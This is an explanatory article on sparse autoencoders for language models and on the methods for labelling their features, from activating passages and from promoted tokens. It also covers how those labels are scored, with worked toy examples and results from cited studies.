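# Labelling Sparse Autoencoder Features by Their Tokens, and How Reliable the Labels Are When Models Reason Less in Text

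## How a sparse autoencoder splits a model's activations into features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers use to study the inside of a larger one, usually a large language model. As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers, called activations, that people can't interpret by looking at them. An SAE rewrites each list as a sum of a few patterns, called features, from a very large stock. Some features match things that people recognise. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) found a feature in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet that is active on both mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge.

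The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to work out what computation a trained network performs. Developers now publish SAEs for their own models. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers seven Qwen models, and Google has released a similar set for its Gemma 3 models. The features in these collections are given as numbers, so a person or program has to give each one a label, which is a short description in words.

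### From one token to the next

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, usually of tens of thousands. Most current language models are transformers, which pass the text through a stack of similar layers. Much SAE work relies on the account of transformers in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

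The model first looks up each token in a table, the embedding, which holds one vector (a list of numbers) per token. In Qwen3.5-27B that vector has 5,120 numbers. It becomes the starting value of the residual stream, the vector that the model keeps at each position in the text and that every layer reads and adds to. A layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from earlier positions, so that the vector at "bank" can come to reflect the word "river" six tokens before. The other part, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on one position at a time: it computes a set of intermediate values, its neurons, and combines them into an output. Both parts add their output to what is already there. After layer i the residual stream is therefore

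r_i = r_(i−1) + a_i + m_i

where a_i is the attention output, m_i is the MLP output and r_0 is the embedding. Whatever one layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer subtracts it.

The unembedding, which follows the last layer, is a matrix with one vector for each token in the vocabulary. The model multiplies the final residual-stream vector by each of these vectors, number by number, and adds up the products to get one score per token, called a logit. It turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total of all the results. It then uses these probabilities to pick a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process for the next position.

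A transformer with no layers would feed the embedding straight into the unembedding, so it could learn only which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". The layers provide everything else a transformer does. The residual stream is therefore tied to tokens at its start and end, but fairly unconstrained by them in between. Elhage and colleagues found that in large models, the embedding and unembedding vectors lie mostly within a small fraction of the available dimensions. Layers can use the remaining dimensions to pass information to one another.

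### Why single neurons respond to unrelated things

Some neurons stand for one thing, but many do not. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studied a transformer with a single layer and 512 neurons. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to ask for a web page). The individual numbers in the residual stream are even less likely to be meaningful. Every layer reads and writes the stream through matrices, so one could rotate the whole space and adjust the matrices to match, and the model would behave exactly the same with different numbers in every slot.

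The usual explanation for the mixed neurons is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has dimensions. It does this by giving each feature its own direction, a particular pattern across many numbers. For example, the direction that Bricken and colleagues found for Arabic script draws noticeably on 27 of the 512 neurons. A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at exact right angles to one another, but it has room for many more that are almost at right angles.

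Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that small networks use this room. They trained a network to compress five artificial features, some more important than others, into two numbers and then recover all five. The network kept only the two most important features when all five were usually present, but when each feature was rare, it stored more than two, in directions that overlapped. Because of the overlap, one active feature looks like slight activity in its neighbours. This does little harm when features are rare, because two of them seldom occur together and a network can filter out faint activity by setting everything below some level to zero.

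Showing that large language models do the same is harder, because nobody knows in advance what their features are. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, avoided this problem by treating each token as a feature. They measured how much the unembedding vectors overlap in four families of open models, from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. These models represent more than fifty thousand tokens in at most a few thousand dimensions. The average squared overlap fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of dimensions, as their theory of strong superposition predicts. This result for tokens does not directly show that abstract features overlap in the same way.

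Superposition is probably not the only reason neurons respond to unrelated things. Bricken and colleagues also report models trained so that only one neuron was active at a time, which rules out superposition, and the neurons still mixed unrelated things. To see why, suppose a model has one neuron that is either on or off, and must handle four equally likely situations that each call for a different next token. If the neuron is on in just one situation, the model predicts perfectly there and guesses among three tokens elsewhere, for an average loss (the prediction error that training tries to reduce) of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron is on in two situations, the model always guesses between two tokens and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69, so training favours the mixed neuron.

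Some researchers think the field gave up on neurons too early. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the units that make Llama 3.1 8B match a verb to its subject ("the parents are", "the parent is"). About 200 MLP neurons reproduced the behaviour almost completely, and it took at least as many SAE features to do the same. This test counts the units that carry a behaviour, but even a small set of units can be hard to describe one by one. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that learned features score higher than neurons on standard tests of how well a person or program can describe a unit. It also finds that many features of transcoders, close relatives of SAEs that imitate an MLP's computation, are effectively individual neurons.

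### The encoder, the decoder and the sparsity constraint

Suppose that features are directions and that only a few are active at once. An activation vector is then roughly a weighted sum of a few directions, and the task is to find both the directions and the weights from the vectors alone. When there are more directions than numbers in the vector, infinitely many combinations give the same sum, but very few of them use only a handful of directions. Mathematicians have long studied how to find these sparse combinations, under the names dictionary learning and compressed sensing. An SAE is an approximate method that takes little computation and is simple enough to train on billions of vectors.

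It consists of two equations, here in nearly the form that McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) use in *Gemma Scope 2*, the paper on Google's release:

z = act(W_enc x + b_enc)

x_hat = W_dec z + b_dec

The first equation is the encoder. The activation vector x is, for instance, the residual stream at one position after one layer. Each row of W_enc is the encoder direction for one feature, and multiplying that row by x gives a score for how strongly the feature is present. The bias b_enc shifts the score up or down, and the function act turns low scores into zero. The result, z, has one activation per feature, nearly all of them zero.

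The second equation is the decoder. Each column of W_dec is one feature's decoder direction, which is what that feature contributes to the vector when it is active. The SAE multiplies each column by its feature's activation, then adds the results and a fixed offset, b_dec, to get x_hat, a reconstruction of x.

Training adjusts the matrices and biases to make the squared difference between x and x_hat small while keeping few features active. Without the limit on active features, an SAE with more features than x has numbers could copy x, and its features would be no easier to interpret than x itself. Researchers impose this sparsity in several ways. Early SAEs used the ReLU function, which sets negative scores to zero, along with a penalty on the sum of activations. That penalty also shrinks the activations of features that should be active. TopK SAEs keep only the K highest scores. JumpReLU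 SAEs keep each score above a threshold learned for that feature, and the Gemma Scope 2 SAEs combine this with a penalty on the number of active features.

For Qwen3.5-27B, the Qwen Team trained a separate SAE for each of the 64 layers, splitting 5,120 numbers into about 80,000 features, of which 50 or 100 are active at a time. The SAEs in Gemma Scope 2 have from about 16,000 to a million features. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with fewer than 300 active on an average token. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. About 65% of the features in the largest SAE were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

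A feature's encoder and decoder directions usually differ, even though both concern the same pattern. If two features had similar decoder directions and their encoder directions matched these exactly, each feature would respond to the other's input. Bricken and colleagues found three features for base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary letters and digits, whose decoder directions were close together but whose encoder directions were further apart, which kept the three cases distinct. In a commentary that appears with their paper, Neel Nanda compared the two directions across features and found a median cosine similarity of only 0.5, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. Evidence about what switches a feature on is therefore not enough to establish what the feature adds, or vice versa.

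### A toy model with three numbers

For example, suppose a model has a residual stream of three numbers and a vocabulary of four tokens. Unlike real models, it has no normalisation step before the unembedding. Its final residual stream is x = (2, 0, 1).

| Token | Unembedding vector | Logit for (2, 0, 1) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| ice | (2, 0, 0) | 4.0 | 71% |
| snow | (1.5, 0.5, 0) | 3.0 | 26% |
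| tax | (0, 2, 0) | 0.0 | 1% |
| the | (0.2, 0.2, 0) | 0.4 | 2% |

The logit of "snow", for example, is 1.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 3. Every unembedding vector has a zero in third place, so changing the third number from 1 to 50 would not change the logits or the predicted next token. Earlier in the stream, though, a later layer could still use that number. This is an exaggerated version of real transformers, where tokens take up part of the space and layers can use the rest.

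Now add an SAE that uses ReLU and has b_dec = 0. One of its features has the encoder direction (1, 0, −0.5), the bias −0.5 and the decoder direction (0.9, 0.1, 0.4). On x = (2, 0, 1) the encoder gives

1 × 2 + 0 × 0 − 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 = 1.0

which is positive, so ReLU leaves it alone and the feature activates at 1.0. The decoder then contributes 1.0 × (0.9, 0.1, 0.4) to the reconstruction. That leaves (1.1, −0.1, 0.6) of the original vector for other features to supply, and whatever they fail to supply is error.

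If the third number rises from 1 to 3, the encoder's sum falls to 2 − 1.5 − 0.5 = 0 and the feature switches off. The logits don't change, so the four tokens can't show everything the feature depends on. The third number has a negative weight in the feature's encoder direction and a positive one in its decoder direction, so a high value keeps the feature off, but the feature adds to that number whenever it is on.

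### Features without names

An SAE is trained only on vectors, so training gives the toy feature seven numbers and no label. Researchers usually label a feature using the model's input and output tokens. For the input, they collect activating examples, the passages on which the feature is most active, and commonly have another language model summarise what the passages share. For the output, they list the promoted tokens, those whose logits rise most when the feature is active.

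Sometimes the tokens that activate a feature and the tokens it promotes match so well that the feature's label is hardly in doubt. In the one-layer model of Bricken and colleagues, Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which their Arabic-script feature is active. The tokens that the feature promotes most are mainly pieces of Arabic characters. This match is some evidence for the label, because the SAE's training did not use the model's output.

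But that model has only one layer, so its features are close to both the input and output tokens. In a deep model, a feature may hold an intermediate result that only later layers use, as the toy model's third number could. Features can be even further from the tokens in latent reasoning, where a model passes its intermediate steps forward as vectors and never writes them as text. It is unclear how much we can learn about those steps from the input and output tokens.

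## Labelling a feature by the text that activates it

A person can label a feature by reading its activating examples, as Bricken and colleagues did for some features and neurons. One of them read passages from every level of activation, without knowing whether they came from a feature or a neuron, and proposed a meaning. He then scored the meaning out of 14, based on his confidence in it, how specific it was, and how well it fitted the passages and the promoted tokens. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, so he could not think of a meaning for at least half of the neurons. He scored 162 features and neurons in total, but an SAE can have millions of features.

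Language models now read most of the text used to label features. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) had GPT-4 label the neurons of a much smaller model, GPT-2 XL, and predict each neuron's activity from its label. OpenAI released labels for all 307,200 neurons. Over 1,000 labels scored at least 0.8, where 1 is a perfect prediction, but the vast majority scored poorly. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) found high error rates even among the highest-confidence labels.

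Neurons often respond to unrelated things, which a short label can't cover, so features were an obvious next target. Bricken and colleagues applied the method to features using Claude 2, and Templeton and colleagues did so using Claude 3 Opus. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) then built an open-source pipeline and tested most of its design choices in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*.

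### From passages to a label

The pipeline starts with a corpus, a large collection of text. Paulo and colleagues ran 10 million tokens through the model in stretches of 256 and computed the SAE's feature activations at every position. This shows where each feature was active and how strongly. They cut out a 32-token passage around each active position and chose 40 passages per feature.

The pipeline next marks the active tokens in each passage, using a format that EleutherAI, the research group behind it, described in a July 2024 blog post. For example, a feature for idioms might come with the passage "he was <<over the moon>> to find", followed by the activation strength of each marked token. The explainer model, Llama 3.1 70B, reads all 40 passages and has to state briefly what the marked text has in common. Labelling a million features this way would cost about $200.

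Paulo and colleagues illustrate this with a feature that is active in fragments such as "will contractively return", "a return of responsibility", "want to quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat". It is inactive in nearly all other text, including a list of frozen pizzas and snacks. The explainer's label describes the feature as "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change" that often indicate a return or reversal.

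A second model, the scorer, tests the label by using it to predict which of five new fragments activate the feature. It picks "We needed to go back", "The term 'regression' was" and "game species were driven", and rejects one about a baritone and one about students entering somewhere. The label is good enough for this test, but it isn't quite right. It mentions only prepositions and verbs, but "regression" is a noun, as is "return" in "a return of responsibility". It also refers to movement or change, which is a much broader idea than going back.

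A stronger explainer model improves labels only up to a point. When a scorer used the labels to pick out activating passages, its median accuracy was 0.70 with labels from Llama 3.1 8B and 0.74 or 0.75 with labels from Llama 3.1 70B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human. With randomly assigned labels, it was 0.51. Giving the explainer more passages helped only a little, with a median of 0.71 for 10 passages, 0.74 for 40 and 0.73 for 60.

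### Strong and weak examples

A feature's label depends on which passages the explainer sees. The simplest choice is to show only those where the feature is most active, but features often respond to a wider range of text when they are weakly active. When Bricken and colleagues' Arabic-script feature was strongly active, 98% of the tokens were in Arabic script, compared with 25% when it was barely active. Templeton and colleagues' Golden Gate Bridge feature also responds weakly to similar bridges and other monuments.

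Paulo and colleagues compared labels written from the strongest passages with labels written from passages at all levels of activation. The strongest passages led to narrower labels, which were better at ruling out text where the feature is off but missed more of the text where it is weakly on. On average the difference was small, with a median detection accuracy of 0.72 against 0.74. For single features it could be large, and in either direction:

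| Feature | Passages shown | Label, in short | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 8, no. 209 | Strongest only | Buffers that separate or protect | 0.74 |
| Layer 8, no. 209 | All levels | Buffers, zones and cushions, but also "buff" and "Buffy" | 0.93 |
| Layer 32, no. 293 | Strongest only | Food, eating and leftovers | 0.89 |
| Layer 32, no. 293 | All levels | Tokens near prepositions, articles and words of possession | 0.54 |

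The first feature seems to respond partly to the letters "buff", which was not apparent from the passages that activate it most strongly. The second feature had a pattern that was clear in its strongest passages but hard to see in the weaker ones.

Templeton and colleagues are not too concerned about weak activations, because strong ones have the most effect on what the model does. That is a fair reason to accept the narrower label when explaining the model's behaviour, but it is less help to someone using the feature as a detector, who will also encounter weak activations. Since generating a label takes little compute, a pipeline could write one from each kind of sample and keep whichever does better on new passages from all activation levels. If the new passages also come only from the strongest activations, as in much earlier work, the test can't show that a label is too narrow.

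### What the scores measure

Bills and colleagues introduced simulation scoring, in which a scorer reads the label and a new passage and predicts how active the feature is on each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. It is 1 if they rise and fall together exactly and about 0 if they are unrelated.

For example, suppose a feature is active on "stop", but only after "don't" or "won't". The sentence "They won't stop at the next stop." has eight tokens if each word and the full stop count as one. The feature's real activations are 0, 0, 8, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0. A scorer given the label "the word stop" would predict 0, 0, 8, 0, 0, 0, 8, 0, which has a correlation of about 0.65 with the real activations. In a sentence without the second "stop", the same label would score a perfect 1. As EleutherAI points out, simulation therefore scores overly broad labels too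 highly unless the test passages include counterexamples.

Simulation scoring also favours features that follow single words. Bricken and colleagues shuffled the weights of their one-layer model, which destroyed whatever it had learned, and trained an SAE on the result. This SAE's features had a higher median simulation score than those from the real model, because many of them were active on just one token. A high score therefore shows that a feature is easy to predict, but it doesn't show that the feature matters to the model.

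Detection is a simpler test. The scorer is given whole passages and identifies which ones activate the feature, but doesn't need to find the specific token responsible. Paulo and colleagues used 100 activating passages per feature, ten from each tenth of the activation range, and 100 others chosen at random. Detection cost about a sixth as much as the cheapest form of simulation, which makes it practical to test weak activations too.

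The random passages are the weak point, because few of them are close to the feature's subject. The label "the word stop" would probably score perfectly, since random passages rarely contain the word. If the inactive passages all contained "stop" in other settings, such as "bus stop", its accuracy would fall to 50%. An even mix of active and inactive passages is also very unlike ordinary text. Suppose a feature is active in one passage in 1,000, and a scorer using its label correctly classifies 90% of active and 90% of inactive passages. Out of 100,000 passages, the scorer would correctly pick 90 and wrongly pick 9,990, so fewer than 1% of its picks would be right.

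Bricken and colleagues tried weighting the simulation test to match ordinary text. Nearly all the weight then fell on text where the feature is off, so a label could score well by leading the scorer to predict zero almost everywhere, while a few false alarms were enough to ruin a useful label's score. It seems better to choose inactive passages that are close to the feature's subject, as some newer pipelines do.

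Fuzzing tests whether a label identifies the right tokens. The scorer is given passages with some tokens marked and classifies the marks as correct or incorrect. In EleutherAI's version, five of every seven passages had the correct marks, and the other two had marks on random inactive tokens. The scorer was very bad at spotting the incorrect marks.

A label can do well on fuzzing and badly on detection, or the reverse, because fuzzing tests whether the label helps to recognise the right words once they are marked, while detection tests whether it helps to pick out the right passages. Paulo and colleagues give the example of a feature that is active on verbs such as "is" in sentences like "This is needed because Magento". Its label, which describes verbs that link a subject to additional information, scored 0.90 on fuzzing. But most English passages contain such a verb, so the label hardly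 helps with detection, where it scored 0.43, worse than guessing.

They compared the scores across 800 labels to see how far the scores agree in general. They also asked people to rate how well 81 labels described passages on which the features were active. Their comparison includes two more scores, embedding and surprisal. Embedding measures how similar a label is to a passage according to a small language model, and surprisal measures how much a label helps a model predict the passage.

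| Score | Correlation with simulation | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Simulation | – | 0.60 |
| Detection | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| Embedding | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Surprisal | 0.15 | 0.34 |

Fuzzing and simulation agree well because both depend on finding the right tokens. The human ratings seem to depend on this too, because the top mark was for a label that "describes the activation of the tokens".

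Intervention scoring looks at what the feature does to the model's output. Paulo and colleagues cut each passage off at the first token where the feature is active and let the model write up to eight more tokens, once normally and once with the feature turned up. The scorer then estimates how likely the label is as a description of each continuation. The score is an average over many passages:

S = average of [log p(label | text with the feature turned up) − log p(label | normal text)]

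If the scorer gives the label "reputation" a probability of 2% after the altered text and 0.5% after the normal text, that passage contributes ln 4, or about 1.4. Turning a feature up far enough would make the model repeat itself, and almost any feature would then be easy to describe, so the researchers adjusted the strength of each feature until all of them changed the model's predictions by the same amount.

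The labels in this test come from the tokens that the feature makes more likely rather than from the passages that activate it. On average, features with low fuzzing scores did slightly better on this test. One feature in layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B makes the model write words about reputation, although the text that activates it has no simple description. A feature may therefore score low on the other tests because its label was based on the text that activates it instead of its effect on the model's output.

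### How much the scores vary

A score is useful for judging a single feature only if a second run would give much the same result. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) tested this on about 250 features each from Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They changed the corpus, the random choice of passages, the explainer model or the wording of the label, and measured how much of the variation in scores reflected consistent differences between features.

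Detection scores were the most consistent. When the explainer changed, lasting differences between features made up 75% of the variation in these scores for Pythia and 85% for Apertus. When a different random sample of passages was taken from the same corpus, those shares were only 18% and 7%, and the shares for simulation scores were about zero. The ten features with the best detection scores in one sample were hardly more likely than any others to be in the top ten in the next. Averages over many features were much steadier. Mean detection scores for Pythia stayed between 0.66 and 0.69 across four corpora. These scores are therefore better support for a general statement about an SAE than for a statement about one of its features.

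Fuzzing was unreliable whatever the researchers changed, even when they only reworded the label. This is hard to reconcile with Paulo and colleagues' finding that fuzzing agrees best with human ratings. The difference may be partly due to the amount of text. Each corpus in the newer study had 320,000 tokens, about a thirtieth as many as Paulo and colleagues used, which left fewer activating passages to choose from. Nobody seems to have run both tests on the same labels. Until someone does, a single fuzzing score is weak evidence about any one feature.

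### Pipelines that run their own tests

According to *Circuit Insights* (2025), most later pipelines follow the same basic plan, although some change which model writes the label. For example, Choi and colleagues trained the small model Llama 3.1 8B specifically to describe neurons. Some pipelines make a bigger change by going beyond the passages in the corpus and writing new text to test their labels.

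*SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) has GPT-5 propose four labels from the ten passages that activate a feature most strongly, then write sentences that should also activate it. The pipeline runs each sentence through the model that contains the feature, measures the activation, and keeps, changes or drops the label. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts SAE features and their labels, described one feature in the model Qwen3-4B as responding to English contractions with "n't". The feature was inactive on "won't" and "don't", so SAGE narrowed the label to "can't".

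In all 12 layers tested, a model was better at writing sentences that activated the feature when it used SAGE's labels. In one layer of GPT-OSS-20B, the success rate rose from 0.12 to 0.67. The labels improved predictions on existing text much less, and in one layer not at all. This difference is not surprising, because SAGE improves its labels by writing sentences that activate the feature. The study covered only ten features per layer.

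*From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that can label features without a corpus. It puts every token in the vocabulary into a short template, such as "The" followed by the token, and records which ones activate the feature. It then tests the label on prompts that should activate the feature and on near misses that should not. If a is the share of the first set that activates the feature and b is the share of the near misses that does not, the score is 2ab/(a + b). A broad label with a = 1 and b = 0.2 scores only 0.33.

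On 100 features of Gemma 2 2B, labels that started from these templates scored 88.5%, against 91.4% for labels that started from corpus passages. So a corpus isn't always necessary, but a template of two or three tokens would miss a feature that needs a long context unless the pipeline extended the template. The pipeline also writes a label for what each feature does to the output. The two labels differed in meaning for 70.7% of the features where both were reliable.

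*SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses a specially trained model to write the label from the feature's decoder direction, without any activating text.

### What the procedure assumes

Labelling a feature by its activating text assumes that every activation falls on a readable token. This always holds in an ordinary language model, though the feature may be about earlier words. A 32-token passage usually includes those words, but Paulo and colleagues expect passages of this length to fail for features that depend on longer stretches of text. The assumption breaks down in latent reasoning, where some positions have no token to mark.

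The corpus also has to contain text that activates the feature. In a 131,000-feature SAE for Gemma 2 9B, an average of 15% of the features in each layer never activated on Paulo and colleagues' 10 million tokens. On text closer to the SAE's training data, only 1% never activated, so the first corpus lacked the right text for most of the inactive features. An inactive feature is easy to notice, but if a feature has two uses and the corpus contains only one, its label will look complete, and tests on new passages from the same corpus will support it.

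Finally, the explainer must identify what the passages share and put it into words. OpenAI warned that a neuron might represent something people have no word for. Even an obvious pattern can fit more than one label. For example, a neuron that is active on full stops might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might count sentences. EleutherAI found a feature in a small Pythia model that was active on various function words and punctuation marks, and the explainer could find no pattern in them. When the researchers also gave the explainer the feature's promoted tokens, which included "she", "her" and "herself", it corrected its label.

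## Labelling a feature by the tokens it promotes

EleutherAI calculated which tokens its Pythia feature promotes from the weights of the model and the SAE. The calculation is short and needs no corpus. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) divides labelling methods into those based on a feature's input and those based on its output. This calculation is the simplest output-based method, and it applies an older technique, the logit lens, to features.

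### The logit lens

The logit lens, which dates from 2020, applies the unembedding before the last layer. To use it on layer 10 of a 30-layer model, a researcher takes the residual stream after layer 10 at one token position, applies the model's final normalisation, multiplies the result by the unembedding and reads off the tokens with the highest logits. These are the tokens the model would favour if the remaining 20 layers added nothing.

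The unembedding may not be able to decode the vector after layer 10, even though that vector is already part of the final one. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens fails to find plausible predictions in models such as BLOOM and GPT-Neo. According to the documentation for the *Tuned Lens* software, a model may rotate, shift or stretch its representation of the same information from one layer to the next. The unembedding fits only the final representation. The tuned lens therefore learns a correction for each layer, trained to bring that layer's predictions as close as possible to the model's final ones. The Jacobian lens, a newer refinement, first maps the vector forward by its average effect on later outputs.

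### From a vector to a feature

A feature's decoder direction is a vector that the feature adds to the residual stream, so the unembedding can score it too. Each token's score is the product of its unembedding vector and the decoder direction. The toy feature from earlier has the decoder direction (0.9, 0.1, 0.4):

| Token | Unembedding vector | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ice | (2, 0, 0) | 2 × 0.9 | 1.8 |
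| snow | (1.5, 0.5, 0) | 1.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 | 1.4 |
| tax | (0, 2, 0) | 2 × 0.1 | 0.2 |
| the | (0.2, 0.2, 0) | 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 | 0.2 |

The feature promotes the tokens "ice" and "snow", so an explainer model would probably label it "cold weather". The third number in the decoder direction does not affect any of the four scores.

The scores are changes in logits, and a token whose logit rises can still become less likely. When the toy model's final vector is (2, 0, 1), the feature contributes 1.8 to the logit of "ice" and 1.4 to that of "snow". If we subtract the feature's contribution, "ice" has a probability of 56% and "snow" 31%. With the feature on, "ice" rises to 71% but "snow" falls to 26%, because the logit of "ice" rises more. A list of promoted tokens is therefore better evidence of a feature's general theme than of what the model will write next.

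The effect on probabilities also grows faster than the activation. At an activation of 1.0, the toy feature multiplies the probability of "ice" relative to "tax" by about 5, and at 2.0 by about 25. This supports Templeton and colleagues' view that strong activations matter most, at least for features near the end of the model, whose effect on the logits is mostly direct.

### Looking beyond the top ten tokens

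Feature websites usually show only the few tokens with the highest and lowest scores. Bloom and Lin (2024), in *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens*, examined the scores of every token in the vocabulary for features from layer 8 of GPT-2 small. For most features, the scores formed a rough bell curve with a few outliers, which often had an obvious theme. For example, one feature promoted tokens related to statistics, though the tokens at the bottom of its list had no clear theme. Few features had a clear theme at both ends.

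For some features, the top of the list was misleading or unhelpful. Feature 4467's top tokens didn't make clear what it did, but a plot of all its scores showed that it promoted tokens that don't begin with a space. In GPT-2's vocabulary, most tokens that start a new word include the space before it, so this feature probably helps the model predict whether the current word will continue. Several other features also split the vocabulary by spaces and capital letters. Such a feature slightly promotes thousands of tokens, and the top ten may have nothing else in common.

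Bloom and Lin borrowed a statistical test from biology to find these groups systematically. The test ranks all tokens by their score for a feature and checks whether a given set, such as the 2,775 tokens made up entirely of capital letters, ranks unusually high or low. The top tokens for feature 89 were a space followed by two capital letters, but both the test and the text on which the feature was active suggested that it promotes all-capital tokens in general.

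The test can find only sets that a researcher has thought of, and a high score for one set doesn't rule out a better description. For example, feature 2896 scored highly for common boys' names but not for girls' names. It also promoted titles such as "Mr", the tokens it suppressed most were associated with women, and it was often active on punctuation after words like "he" and "his". Researchers had to look at the activating text to see that "boys' names" would have been a poor label.

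### Measuring the change in real runs

All of these scores measure only a feature's direct effect on the logits. In a deep model, the feature also changes what later layers add to the residual stream. Suppose the toy SAE sits one layer before the end, and the last layer adds the third number of the residual stream to the second. The feature adds 0.4 to the third number, so the last layer adds an extra 0.4 to the second. This raises the feature's effect on "tax" from 0.2 to 1.0 and on "snow" from 1.4 to 1.6, but multiplying the decoder direction by the unembedding would still give 0.2 and 1.4.

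The alternative is to turn the feature up while the model runs and see which logits change. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) compared labels from both methods with labels from activating text in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*. Their version of the direct calculation, which they call vocabulary projection, applies the model's final normalisation to the decoder direction before the unembedding. They gave the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens to an explainer model, GPT-4o mini.

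For the measured version, token change, they ran the model on 32 random passages of 32 tokens each, ran it again with the feature held at a high activation, and averaged the change in each token's logit over all positions. They gave the explainer the 20 tokens with the highest average change and the 20 with the lowest. This method captures how later layers respond to the feature, but it forces the feature on in text where it would normally be off. Averaging over random passages could also hide words that the feature promotes only in a particular context.

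The researchers also tried vocabulary projection with the encoder direction instead of the decoder direction, and with the embedding instead of the unembedding. The decoder and unembedding generally gave the best labels, as expected for a method meant to describe output, but the margins of error were wide.

Vocabulary projection also takes little compute. The researchers estimate that labelling every MLP neuron of Gemma 2 2B from activating text takes about 3.9 × 10^16 arithmetic operations, even with a small corpus of 25,000 short passages. Vocabulary projection takes 2.8 × 10^14, about 140 times fewer. Their figure for token change is lower still, at 9.9 × 10^13, but this looks like an underestimate. Token change needs a separate run for each neuron, and one run on 1,024 tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^13 operations by their rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. Their figure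 would therefore cover only about eight neurons.

### One test for the input and one for the output

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested each label in two ways. In the input test, Gemini 1.5 Pro read the label and wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The researchers ran all ten through the model containing the feature and recorded the feature's highest activation in each. The label passed if the average was higher for the sentences meant to activate the feature.

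An unrelated label would pass this test less than 50% of the time for SAE features, because they are usually off. If a feature is off in all ten sentences, both averages are zero and the label fails. This chance pass rate differs from one SAE to another. For neurons, which are almost never exactly zero, it should be close to 50%.

In the output test, the model writes 12 short texts by continuing each of three openings, such as "I think", at four settings of the feature. Two settings turn the feature up and two push it below zero. The researchers do the same with two other features chosen at random, and GPT-4o mini has to pick which of the three sets of texts matches the label, so a random guess would be right one time in three. For a feature labelled "urgent global issues such as epidemics and invasions", the texts with the feature turned up mention a contagious new epidemic, a public health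 emergency and an invasion of worms in a barn. The texts with the feature pushed below zero are about films, software and job prices, so they give GPT-4o mini little help in matching the set to the label.

The study covered 9,600 SAE features from Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-2 small (40 from each layer of each SAE) and 2,560 neurons from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (80 from each layer). Some SAEs read the residual stream and others read MLP outputs. Each cell below gives the percentage of labels that passed the input test, then the percentage that passed the output test.

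| Source of features | Activating text | Vocabulary projection | Token change | All three kinds of evidence, one label | All three labels joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, residual stream | 56.6 / 49.2 | 50.1 / 56.5 | 44.7 / 54.9 | 66.6 / 64.9 | 57.7 / 66.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B, MLP | 50.4 / 35.1 | 20.9 / 37.2 | 22.3 / 40.3 | 55.7 / 48.7 | 31.6 / 49.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, residual stream | 30.3 / 71.8 | 18.2 / 64.2 | 21.4 / 72.0 | 36.0 / 71.2 | 28.5 / 75.4 |
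| Llama 3.1 8B, MLP | 56.4 / 49.6 | 20.2 / 48.2 | 25.4 / 53.1 | 62.7 / 51.6 | 39.1 / 55.5 |
| GPT-2 small, residual stream | 44.4 / 44.1 | 23.7 / 42.8 | 25.4 / 43.4 | 60.4 / 47.2 | 42.4 / 46.9 |
| GPT-2 small, MLP | 39.7 / 34.0 | 6.3 / 38.3 | 6.1 / 36.5 | 50.2 / 37.1 | 24.4 / 37.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, neurons | 85.6 / 36.9 | 71.2 / 45.8 | 74.0 / 43.8 | 86.2 / 41.8 | 84.9 / 44.6 |

Labels from activating text did better on the input test than labels from promoted tokens in every row. The gap was small for Gemma's residual stream but very large for the MLP features. Promoted tokens are therefore a poor guide to what activates a feature, except perhaps in some residual-stream SAEs.

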